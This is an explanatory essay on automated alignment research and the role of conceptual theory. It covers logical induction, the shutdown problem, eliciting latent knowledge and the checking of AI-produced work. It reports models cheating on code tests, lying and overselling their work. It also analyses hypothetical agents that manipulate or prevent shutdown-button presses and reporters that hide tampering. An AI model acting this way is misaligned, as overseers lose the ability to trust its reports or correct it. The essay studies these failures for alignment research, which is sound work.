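# Conceptual alignment theory as a source of problem statements for automated alignment research

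## AI systems as alignment researchers, and what theory is asked to supply

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so it can learn something other than what they wanted. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives examples in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Later models did better, in some cases after quite simple changes to their training. But people can still understand most of what these models produce. Leike thinks that aligning systems whose work people can no longer follow is an unsolved problem.

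In automated alignment research, AI systems do a large share of the work, from running experiments to proposing ideas. The leading AI companies have already begun doing this. A much smaller group of researchers works on alignment theory, asking what an agent or a goal is and what it would mean for a powerful system to accept correction. Whether the automated work needs that theory is disputed.

### Why developers want AI to do alignment research

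The plan goes back to a proposal that Leike published in March 2022, while he worked on OpenAI's alignment team. He borrowed the business term "minimal viable product" (MVP), which means the simplest version of a product that already does its job. He reasoned that people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment, but they could aim for an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. This "alignment MVP" would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more things in parallel. It also would not need access to the open internet. It would relieve a shortage of researchers, because the field had more ideas than people to pursue them. Automation would let an organisation make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power.

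Much of this rests on Leike's premise that judging an alignment idea is often easier than coming up with one, so people could have a model generate a hundred ideas, or a million, and pick the best. The plan fails if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI help. Leike answered that they would then also fail to recognise good proposals from human researchers. He conceded that day-to-day alignment research looks a lot like ordinary machine learning research, so a system close in design to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress in general more than it speeds up alignment.

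Later writers defined the term more strictly, and an alignment MVP now means an AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Such an AI would have to do much more than a fast assistant does, because top experts also decide which problems are worth working on.

OpenAI took up the idea in 2023, when its new Superalignment team, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, gave itself four years to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and have it solve the rest of the problem (AXRP podcast, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that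 such a system could also do alignment research. It says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. Fortune (2026) reported that some people hope this process will produce a breakthrough on alignment, while many AI safety experts fear the process.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe the plan as a chain of AI agents, each more capable than the last. People and copies of the current agent together study how to align the next one. They also estimate the probability that it is safe in one respect, namely that it is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the next agent is deployed and joins the research on its own successor.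 Early in the chain, people choose the targets and research directions while agents run experiments. Later, agents propose entirely new lines of research and new ways of measuring success, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the problem of checking

How much people can leave to AI systems depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, someone can verify success and experts agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the outcome.

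Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. Nobody can state exact rules for it, but people do it reliably and can correct a machine that gets it wrong. The worrying cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, which physicists widely accepted in the nineteenth century until experiment and then special relativity forced them to give it up. In alignment, they count steering a body of research, including deciding which directions deserve effort, as one of these tasks. An AI system can do such a task badly without scheming, because if its trainers reward research that looks right to them, it can learn to make the mistakes they don't notice.

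Researchers hope to improve the checking in two ways. The first, scalable oversight, uses AI help to judge work people cannot easily judge alone. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue over a claim so that a human judge has to settle only one decisive point. Other methods break a large judgement into smaller, easier ones. The second way is to use a proof checker, a program such as Lean that mechanically verifies every step of a formal proof, with no human judgement involved. People can rely on its verdict even if they could never have found or followed the proof themselves. This makes proving a formally stated theorem about as crisp as a research task can be. Scalable oversight applies to more kinds of work, but it still leaves people with judgements to make, and those may be fuzzy too.

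### What AI systems can do in December 2026

On well-defined problems, AI systems now work at or near the level of the best human researchers. An AI agent's "time horizon", as estimated by the evaluation group METR, is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the agent completes half the time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong, then found that the mistake was in the human solution. The same paper lists famous open problems in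 mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow and the "dying percolation conjecture" about random networks on a grid. The percolation proof has a version in Lean, so a computer can check every step. Leike wrote in January that Claude was writing almost all of his alignment team's research code and doing most of the reading of model transcripts, and that Claude models since 3.7 Sonnet had passed the team's interview for research brainstorming.

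Most of these successes are on crisp tasks. METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Over six months at OpenAI, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Brainstorming is fuzzier, but passing an interview is weak evidence that the ideas would have held up.

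### Conceptual alignment theory and agent foundations

Conceptual alignment theory defines and analyses notions such as agency, goals and corrigibility. Readers judge it mainly by argument, which is roughly how the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from other research. In the branch called agent foundations, researchers seek mathematical accounts of agents, their reasoning and their goals. They ask what would make a powerful AI system corrigible, so that it does not resist when people correct it or shut it down. They also ask how many kinds of AI system would show instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek power and resources because these help with almost any goal.

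Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, describes the field's method in *Agent foundations* (2025). He reads mathematics and tries to formulate and prove theorems. He runs no experiments and cannot see what they would add. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and building one to study it would be far too dangerous. He thinks researchers already know the underlying laws (the mathematics of computation and the design of learning algorithms) and have to work out what follows from them. His model is Alan Turing, who developed the theory of computation in 1936 without relying on experiments.

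In a reply to the essay, one reader disputes the comparison, arguing that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a clean mathematical form, and that most mathematics never finds a practical use. The reader adds that people and present AI systems already behave like agents in some respects, so there is little reason to trust a theory about future machines if it explains nothing about either. A second reader responds that information theory and much of Einstein's physics also began with thought alone, and that most experiments come to nothing too. The point about present systems seems the stronger objection. Einstein's theories were eventually tested by measurement, and Altair does not describe how his would be.

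### Three uses for theory

Theory could supply the questions that AI researchers work on. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that the company's coding agents produce. Chandra and colleagues see something similar in physics, where a calculation with a checkable answer comes only after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question of it and made the question calculable. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a physicist might find uninteresting, though the researchers say they cannot quantify this impression. If alignment research is similar, a theorist who turns a loose notion such as corrigibility into an exact conjecture gives many agents something to work on. Leike is less worried, because decisions that call for research taste (a sense of which ideas are promising)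 take up a very small fraction of his colleagues' time, and he thinks models could make up for poor taste by trying many things and filtering the findings. But a decision that takes an hour can determine whether the next month of work is worth doing, so the share of time is weak evidence of how much these decisions matter.

Theory can also set the standards by which people judge the answers. If an AI researcher delivers a training method and reports that it makes models corrigible, people need to know what corrigible means and what result would count against the claim. They cannot put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, and then have to judge how strongly a good score indicates alignment. With a good theory, they might know when to trust the stand-in.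 People already need such standards. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) argues that AI systems often oversell their work and play down its problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Readers without their own standard have little to go on besides the system's description of what it has done.

AI could also advance theory itself. Altair believes that the answers to his questions are already contained in what people know, much as the truth of a conjecture is contained in the axioms and definitions. If he is right, a system that proves theorems quickly could make progress in agent foundations without a laboratory or access to dangerous machines. Its skill at proofs would help less with choosing the definitions, because checking that a theorem about "agents" follows from a definition of agency doesn't test whether the definition fits the systems people are worried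 about.

A person can accept any one of these uses and reject the other two. Someone who trusts experiments above all may still want theorists to propose the questions. They would draw hypotheses from the theory of corrigibility, settle them by testing, and let only people write the theory. Someone else may be happy to let AI systems pursue any question they generate, because running them is cheap, and want theory only for sorting the results. A third person could think existing theory is too undeveloped to direct or judge research, but still expect AI mathematicians to develop it. It is also coherent to use theory for directing and judging research but refuse to let AI systems write it, because whoever chooses the definitions also chooses what will count as success.

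Evidence for one use is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. If an AI system proves a hard theorem in agent foundations, that shows the field can move faster, but not necessarily that the theorem helps anyone align a real model. Crisp theoretical questions could be necessary for automated alignment research, merely useful to it, or a distraction from it. They are necessary if, without them, people could neither direct the research nor judge it well enough to rely on the results. They are merely useful if experiments, measured scores and human review could achieve the same things more slowly. They are a distraction if stating them draws effort towards tidy problems whose answers have little to do with the systems companies build.

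## What makes a question a problem statement

Whether crisp theoretical questions are necessary, useful or a distraction depends partly on what they must contain. A problem statement has four parts: the objects it is about, the property somebody wants them to have, a test that an answer must pass, and a reason why passing that test would matter for alignment.

A problem statement needs specific objects, a property they should have, a way to tell whether an answer succeeds, and a reason for wanting the answer. "Make AI systems corrigible" has a good reason behind it but little else. The systems could be chatbots or machines far more capable than people, "corrigible" is left undefined, and the sentence gives no way to judge an answer. A mathematics competition puzzle usually has every part except the reason. The objects can be the hardest part to supply. In *Agent foundations*, Altair writes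 that researchers in his field are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

Being crisp is different from being formal, meaning written in mathematics, as two examples from the problems below show. "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" is plain English, but anyone who can walk into the room can settle it. A theorist can describe an agent with sets, probabilities and equations, but if the agent is also required to "otherwise" do its job well, experts can still disagree about what "otherwise" allows. Formality cannot make the fourth part crisp, because people have to argue about whether an answer would matter.

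### Logical induction

Someone who knows exactly what a program does can still be unsure what it will output if they have not had time to work it out. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and by the laws of probability a claim cannot be less likely than something that implies it. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

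In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a better account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. According to them, a major obstacle was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution. Earlier writers had relied on lists of properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper collects 17 of these properties. For instance, a good reasoner that can't work out a remote digit of π should give about a 10% chance to the digit being a 7. It should also expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

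Such a list is not yet a problem statement. A researcher who took the whole of this one as the goal could not have succeeded, because no computable method can have beliefs that become logically consistent in the limit and also become certain of every general claim as it sees more and more of the claim's instances.

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list with a single condition, which they state in terms of a stock market. It has these components:

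- A deductive process is a program that publishes a growing, finite list of sentences day by day. It might publish, on day n, every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A market is a computable sequence of prices. Each day it gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1, which serves as the reasoner's probability for that sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
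- A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. A strategy fixes how many shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

On a given day, each assignment of true and false to the sentences gives a value for a trader's holdings, cash included. The assignments that count are those that obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agree with everything the deductive process has published by then. The trader exploits the market if the values from these assignments, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

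Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the sentence, the trader could lose everything it has spent. After that, every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day indefinitely and the market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it spends $5 on ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. Once the deductive process publishes a proof that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one is true.

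The word "continuous" in the definition of a trader also matters. A sentence could mean "my price today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy it at every price under 50 cents and sell it at every other price, the market would have no stable price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

Garrabrant and colleagues then proved that a computable market can satisfy the criterion. For any one trader, a program can find prices that cap the trader's gain each day, with the caps shrinking fast enough to total less than $1. The proof lists all efficiently computable traders, puts each on a budget, and combines them into one "supertrader", giving less weight to traders later in the list. If any of these traders could exploit the market, so could the supertrader. The algorithm sets each day's prices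 to prevent the supertrader from exploiting the market, so none of the traders can exploit it either.

"Logical Induction" designs its algorithm to meet only two of the 17 properties, that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten more followed as theorems. For example, the second property implies that the price of a sentence must settle down, because if it swung back and forth forever, a trader could buy at the low points and sell at the high ones.

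Much of the progress seems to have come from finding the criterion. Under the original rule against exploitable beliefs, a bookmaker could exploit a reasoner just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner did not. The philosopher Ian Hacking called for a weaker, more realistic rule in 1967, as did Ellery Eells in 1990. The version with efficient traders and bounded losses came decades later, and the construction that satisfies it takes up about nine pages. This is only suggestive, since few people worked on the problem in between and page counts are a poor measure of effort. Whether a market satisfies the criterion is a mathematical question, but whether the criterion was the right one was a matter of judgement. The main evidence for it was that many properties people had wanted for other reasons turned out to follow from it.

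The case for its importance to alignment is less direct. Garrabrant and colleagues hope designers can build reliable systems more easily by comparing practical methods with an ideal one whose behaviour they understand. They say the algorithm is not for practical use. It is extremely slow, and they prove that no computable formula can give the time any such reasoner will take to become confident of a given theorem.

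### The shutdown problem

Stuart Armstrong posed an early version of the second problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagines an AI watched by a person with a finger on a detonator. The threat does not make the AI safe, because the AI can try to seize control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong asked what would change if the AI were indifferent to the explosion. A reference page on the forum LessWrong, also called *Utility indifference*, credits him with inventing a crisp problem but not with solving it.

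Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the idea into a small mathematical model. The agent takes an action, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action. It has a utility function, which gives every possible course of events a score, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected score. The programmers supply one function, N, for normal operation, which may contain mistakes. A second function, S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a function U that meets five requirements:

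1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives it a reason to build other agents, or successors to itself, only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues N.

The obvious combination uses N when nobody presses the button and S when somebody does. It fails whenever the two cases differ in value. If normal operation earns 10 points and shutting down earns 3, the agent will give up some points to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns 20 instead, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers.

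Utility indifference adds a correction that makes the two cases equal. For a first action a, the agent's utility is

U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a), if somebody does

where f(a) is the expected value of N if nobody presses the button, minus the expected value of S if somebody does, given action a. In the example with 10 and 3 points, the correction is 7, so the agent expects 10 either way.

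This meets the first requirement because the correction depends only on the first action. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can raise its score only by doing what S rewards, which is shutting down. The correction also removes the simple incentives to interfere, because the agent will no longer accept any loss in N just to make a press more or less likely. Before any press, the agent acts exactly as one pursuing N would if it were sure nobody would press the button. Soares and colleagues count this as meeting the fifth requirement, with reservations.

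The fourth requirement is not met at all. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would lower the agent's score by a hundredth of a point. The agent leaves the feature out. Even if this choice is catastrophic according to S, the correction grows to cancel the loss, so the agent still ends up a hundredth of a point ahead. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however bad the result according to S. A variant of Armstrong's avoids the failure, but agents that use it act as if they held false beliefs and accept bad bets.

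The second and third requirements fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 if the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads, which breaks the second. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

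Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They are less hopeful about the machinery problem, because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. Someone has to specify how much time and effort an agent should devote to keeping its creations under control. Without a limit, the agent might use its resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down. The model also takes S as given, although it is hard to say what shutting down means for an agent halfway through putting up a building. Stopping every machine at once may endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building first would require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

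So the question is formal, but only parts of it are crisp. In the three-step model, anyone can calculate whether a proposed U gives the agent a reason to build the arm. But they can't calculate whether U strikes the right balance between the fourth and fifth requirements, because nobody has specified that balance.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the test clearer in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He says a solution should consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting them can be shut down, and a way of training agents to meet them. He also proves three theorems for a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues considered. Together they suggest that an agent with preferences fine-grained enough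 to be useful will often care whether someone presses the button. If it is also patient enough to be useful, it will give up something now to influence whether someone presses the button later.

Each theorem rests on conditions, and an agent that is sure to leave the shutdown button alone has to violate at least one of them. For each condition, researchers can ask whether they could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would help. In a first look, Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. His version of the problem is clearer partly because it does not require the agent to pass its obedience on to the agents it builds, which is the requirement that utility indifference failed most completely.

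People can still dispute the reason for wanting an answer. Soares and colleagues do not expect anyone to install such a button. They study it as a small example of corrigibility, and they think the framework that works will probably look nothing like theirs. The reader who disputed Altair's comparison with Turing also asks how far the AI systems we need to align behave like agents. If a trained model does not have stable preferences, a theorem about preferences may be little help in predicting what it will do when someone tries to turn it off.

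### Eliciting latent knowledge

The third problem uses very little mathematics. It comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they rated highly. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. The AI must in some sense register the tampering, or it could not predict the picture. The problem is to train the AI to report what it knows.

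An obvious approach is to add a component, the "reporter", that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answers and hope it will stay honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers. When the video hides a theft, only the translator reports it. If the training answers contained mistakes, the simulator would score higher than the translator because it would reproduce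 them.

ARC tests training strategies informally, through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer the training questions. The builder then says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world. The breaker wins the round by describing a bad reporter that the training could produce instead, such as the human simulator. The builder then changes the strategy, and they play again. ARC's goal is a strategy for which nobody can think of a counterexample, despite trying hard.

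A counterexample can be unlikely, as long as it is neither contradictory nor physically impossible. In the main test case, both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables joined by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real AI would be much messier, but they still require a strategy to work in this case because it is possible. They also argue that it would be very odd for a strategy to work on messy, realistic systems but fail on this simple one. Because likelihood doesn't matter, the players don't have to argue about how probable each scenario is, which would be hard to settle. But the breaker can also defeat a strategy that would have worked on every system anyone actually builds.

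The game has a clear result only when a strategy fails. When the breaker describes a bad reporter that fits all the training data, other researchers can follow the argument and will usually agree that the strategy has failed. If no breaker has defeated a strategy so far, a better one still might.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for proposals in early 2022. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers entries received before 14 January. ARC evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. A summary written by a language model in Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)* puts the contest totals at 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, with prizes of $50,000 and $100,000 still unclaimed. According to the same summary, no proposal has survived the game. If these figures are right, the problem statement was clear enough for many outsiders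 to attempt, and the organisers could rank partial answers well enough to pay for them. Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

The reason for wanting an answer is also clearer here than in the other cases. People who train an AI on their own judgements of its results face some version of the vault problem whenever they cannot check those results themselves.

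### Reasoning from a logical falsehood

The fourth question concerns logical counterfactuals, or "counterlogicals", which are claims about what would follow if some logical falsehood were true. They come up when a program chooses between actions. A deterministic program with a given input can produce only one output. To compare three actions, it has to consider what would happen if it produced each of them, and two of those three suppositions contradict its own code. Engineers can often ignore this problem, but a theory of how such a program ought to choose has to address it.

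Ordinary logic can't tell us what would follow if a theorem were false, because everything follows from a contradiction. Mathematicians still give sensible answers to such questions. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, a mathematician would have answered that some elliptic curves (a family of curves that number theorists study) lack a property called modularity. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, logic also allows the answer that 1 = 2. The first answer still seems better, and the problem is to explain why.

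Requiring the reasoner to keep as much of mathematics as possible doesn't determine what it should give up. The mathematician's answer relied on a theorem that connects Fermat's equation to elliptic curves. We now know that this theorem is true and that the curves in question are modular, so anyone who supposes today that Fermat was wrong has to reject the theorem, modularity, or something more basic that both depend on. All of these are true, so logic gives no reason to reject one rather than another.

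Another idea is to accept whatever answer experts find natural, but then the right answer changes with what the experts know. A third is to judge the reasoning by the decisions it leads to. But judging a program's decision requires comparing its result with what would have happened if the program had done something else, and that comparison still needs a definition.

Nobody can yet list the properties that a good answer to the problem of counterlogicals must have. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, says that counterlogicals are "nonexistent objects", so even listing the properties they should satisfy takes philosophical progress. The commenter thinks many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined like this one or too hard to be tractable. A reader who works as a mathematician agrees.

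Logical induction also began with a list of desired properties, but the researchers had a way to test their reasoners. If a sentence is provable, the deductive process eventually publishes it, and anyone can then check whether the earlier probability was good. No later result can show what would have been the case if Fermat's Last Theorem had been false. For this problem, the list of 17 properties requires only that a good reasoner give "reasonable answers". A logical inductor may well give them while the question is open, because its prices have to allow for both possibilities. After the proof, the probability that the theorem is false goes to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee about what the inductor then concludes from supposing that it is false.

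### Which of the four an AI could take on

The logical induction criterion could be given to an AI as a problem statement without changes. If someone had written down only the criterion, the remaining task would have been to prove that a computable market can satisfy it, and a proof checker could have judged the result. That proof now exists, so the natural follow-up is how much slower such a reasoner must run to reach good beliefs in fewer steps. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest this tradeoff as a source of open problems, but someone still has to choose how to measure speed and accuracy. The motivation is the weak part, because the route from an impractical ideal reasoner to a safer AI system is long and mostly unknown.

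An AI could work on parts of the shutdown problem, such as searching for utility functions that meet the first three requirements in the small model, or for agents that violate one of the conditions of Thornley's theorems and remain useful. But the full problem lacks a definition of shutting down and an agreed answer to how much to sacrifice to keep new agents under control. If an AI system filled these gaps, it would be choosing the criteria for judging its own solution.

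An AI could work on eliciting latent knowledge today as a breaker, since people can check the counterexamples it proposes. Using an AI as a builder is riskier. If it is better at building strategies than people are at breaking them, it could produce one that survives only because people missed the flaw. Survival would be stronger evidence if other AI systems acted as breakers and really tried to find flaws, but it still wouldn't be conclusive, because the problem has no positive test that an answer could satisfy once and for all. ARC has since stated another of its questions, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, in fully mathematical form.

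The problem of counterlogicals is not ready to be a problem statement. There is a reason to work on it and a rough idea of what object is needed, but no agreement on what properties the object should have, so there is no way to test a proposed solution. An AI could propose lists of properties and find contradictions in them, as mathematicians did for logical uncertainty. Choosing among the remaining lists would be a fuzzy task, and human judgement is quite possibly unreliable there.

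## The argument that people must know what to ask

For each of the four problems above, somebody had to decide what would count as an answer. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the theory of abstraction, thinks people will face this difficulty whenever they ask AI to do alignment research. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he argues that people who do not understand alignment will fail to get even a very capable AI to solve it for them.

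### The client and the seven red lines

Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch called "The Expert". A client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat sheet this is impossible even with three lines, because a third line perpendicular to the first is parallel to the second. The expert spends a minute trying to explain that nobody can do the job, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

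Wentworth expects people to be in the client's position when they ask an AI for alignment research. His argument has four premises:

1. To outsource intellectual work that they could not do themselves, people must be able to say what they need and recognise a good answer.
2. People lack this understanding when the work is aligning AI much smarter than they are.
3. A more skilled or more honest AI does not supply it.
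4. The resulting failures go unnoticed, so trial and error does not correct them.

He concludes that people's own understanding is the main bottleneck. He advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment research to become more expert in alignment first, especially in the parts that will still be hard when AI is much smarter than people. He doesn't expect anyone to master the subject soon, but he thinks small gains in knowledge will usually lead to slightly better results.

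One of his examples shows how a client can go wrong without any deception. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its proposed plan, and the model gives a reassuring answer. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone. The model is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. Their boss decides to trust the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether people will be happy.

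Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler. The example also describes an early kind of model that only continued a text. Developers now train models to answer questions, which probably ties the answers more closely to what the models have learned, but also to what raters like to hear.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

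The usual reply to the first premise is that people can recognise good work they could never have done. Leike's plan for an alignment MVP depends on this, and in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he states the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second model points to a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. A review printed under Wentworth's essay relies on the same principle. The reviewer argues that if the principle were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no more likely to convince people than someone with a wrong solution.

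In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano the view that checking solutions is generally easy, and gives that view almost no chance of being right. He expects that if he picked a random item in his house, such as a keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would find flaws that he would have paid to avoid if he had known to look for them. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He also says he can't write down a test that only the best refrigerator for him would pass. If somebody gave him a proof that a refrigerator was the best one for him, he couldn't tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about his values.

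Defenders of the principle answer that they only claim checking is easier than doing the work, and both can still be hard. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is still far better than one the buyer could build. One reader adds that buyers can improve their lives by buying things even though they have much less time than a full investigation would take.

The point that checking is easier than producing is a good answer for refrigerators, because a disappointing refrigerator does little harm. But an alignment proposal could be better than anything people would have produced and still contain a flaw that makes a powerful system dangerous. People therefore need to check it well enough for the decision they are about to make, and they may not be able to, even if checking is easier than producing.

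Whether work is easier to check than to produce depends on what the client asks for. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. Someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to check, which can take far more work than making it did. If they had also asked for the two primes, the check would have been easy. Similarly, people can readily confirm a software bug once somebody points it out, but to confirm that no bugs remain, they have to rule out every way the program could go wrong. AI critics can therefore help people reject bad alignment research more than they can help people decide that the remaining work is safe to rely on.

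Selection makes checking even harder. A comment under Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, points out that a process favouring strategies that look promising to a reviewer also favours strategies that fool the reviewer. If people have a model generate a million ideas and keep the most convincing, they may end up with one whose flaw nobody can see. The risk depends on whether the model can produce convincing wrong ideas more easily than right ones, which nobody has measured for alignment research as a whole.

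Some evidence suggests that AI help improves checking. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports experiments in which a weaker model judged a stronger model's answers. In one condition the stronger model only defended its own answer, and in the other an independent critic could also object. The critic made the judge's labels more accurate in three of five pairings of models. The researchers used coding and logic tasks so that a program could verify the answers. They ultimately want to know about work that no program can verify, such as research proposals, and the experiments are weak evidence about that.

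### Splitting the work into parts people can check

Critics also object that the first premise would rule out much of modern business, since most office workers do intellectual work for someone else and nobody could design an entire iPhone alone. Wentworth replies that in most successful cases the client could have done the work, is buying something standardised such as a simple mortgage, or only needs to impress other non-experts. In other cases he expects poor results. He gives the example of his uncle, who is in the septic business and hired someone to write an app to track customers. The app is a mess. Another reader points out that the uncle didn't need to know how to code to see that the app was slow and buggy. Wentworth agrees, but says his uncle would have needed to code to pick out a competent programmer, and couldn't afford to keep hiring until he found one.

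One reader proposes a more precise rule. A non-expert can outsource a project if its success is easy to see, if experts believe they will receive the promised reward, and if some group of experts can do the work. President Kennedy could have offered $500 million for a Moon landing without knowing how to build a rocket, because everyone could have seen whether it succeeded. Louis XV of France could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, although he had the money and a vaccine was possible, because nobody had a standard way to tell whether a medicine worked. By this rule, a non-expert can outsource any achievable project they can split into parts whose success is easy to see.

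The reader accepts that alignment as a whole does not meet these conditions but thinks parts of it do, such as proposing and attacking strategies for eliciting latent knowledge.

This considerably weakens the first premise. A client does not have to know how to do the work, but someone still has to know how to split it and how to tell whether each part succeeded and whether the parts add up to what the client needed. In Wentworth's example, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company cannot test repeatedly. The product fails if any part does, and even after it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether their own part was to blame.

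People could also try to outsource the checking and review only the plan for it. Wentworth compares this to the client in the sketch hiring someone else to study lines and colours, then trying to judge that person's plan for verifying the drawing. He thinks she would do better to draw some lines herself.

### Whether a better AI could make up for an ignorant client

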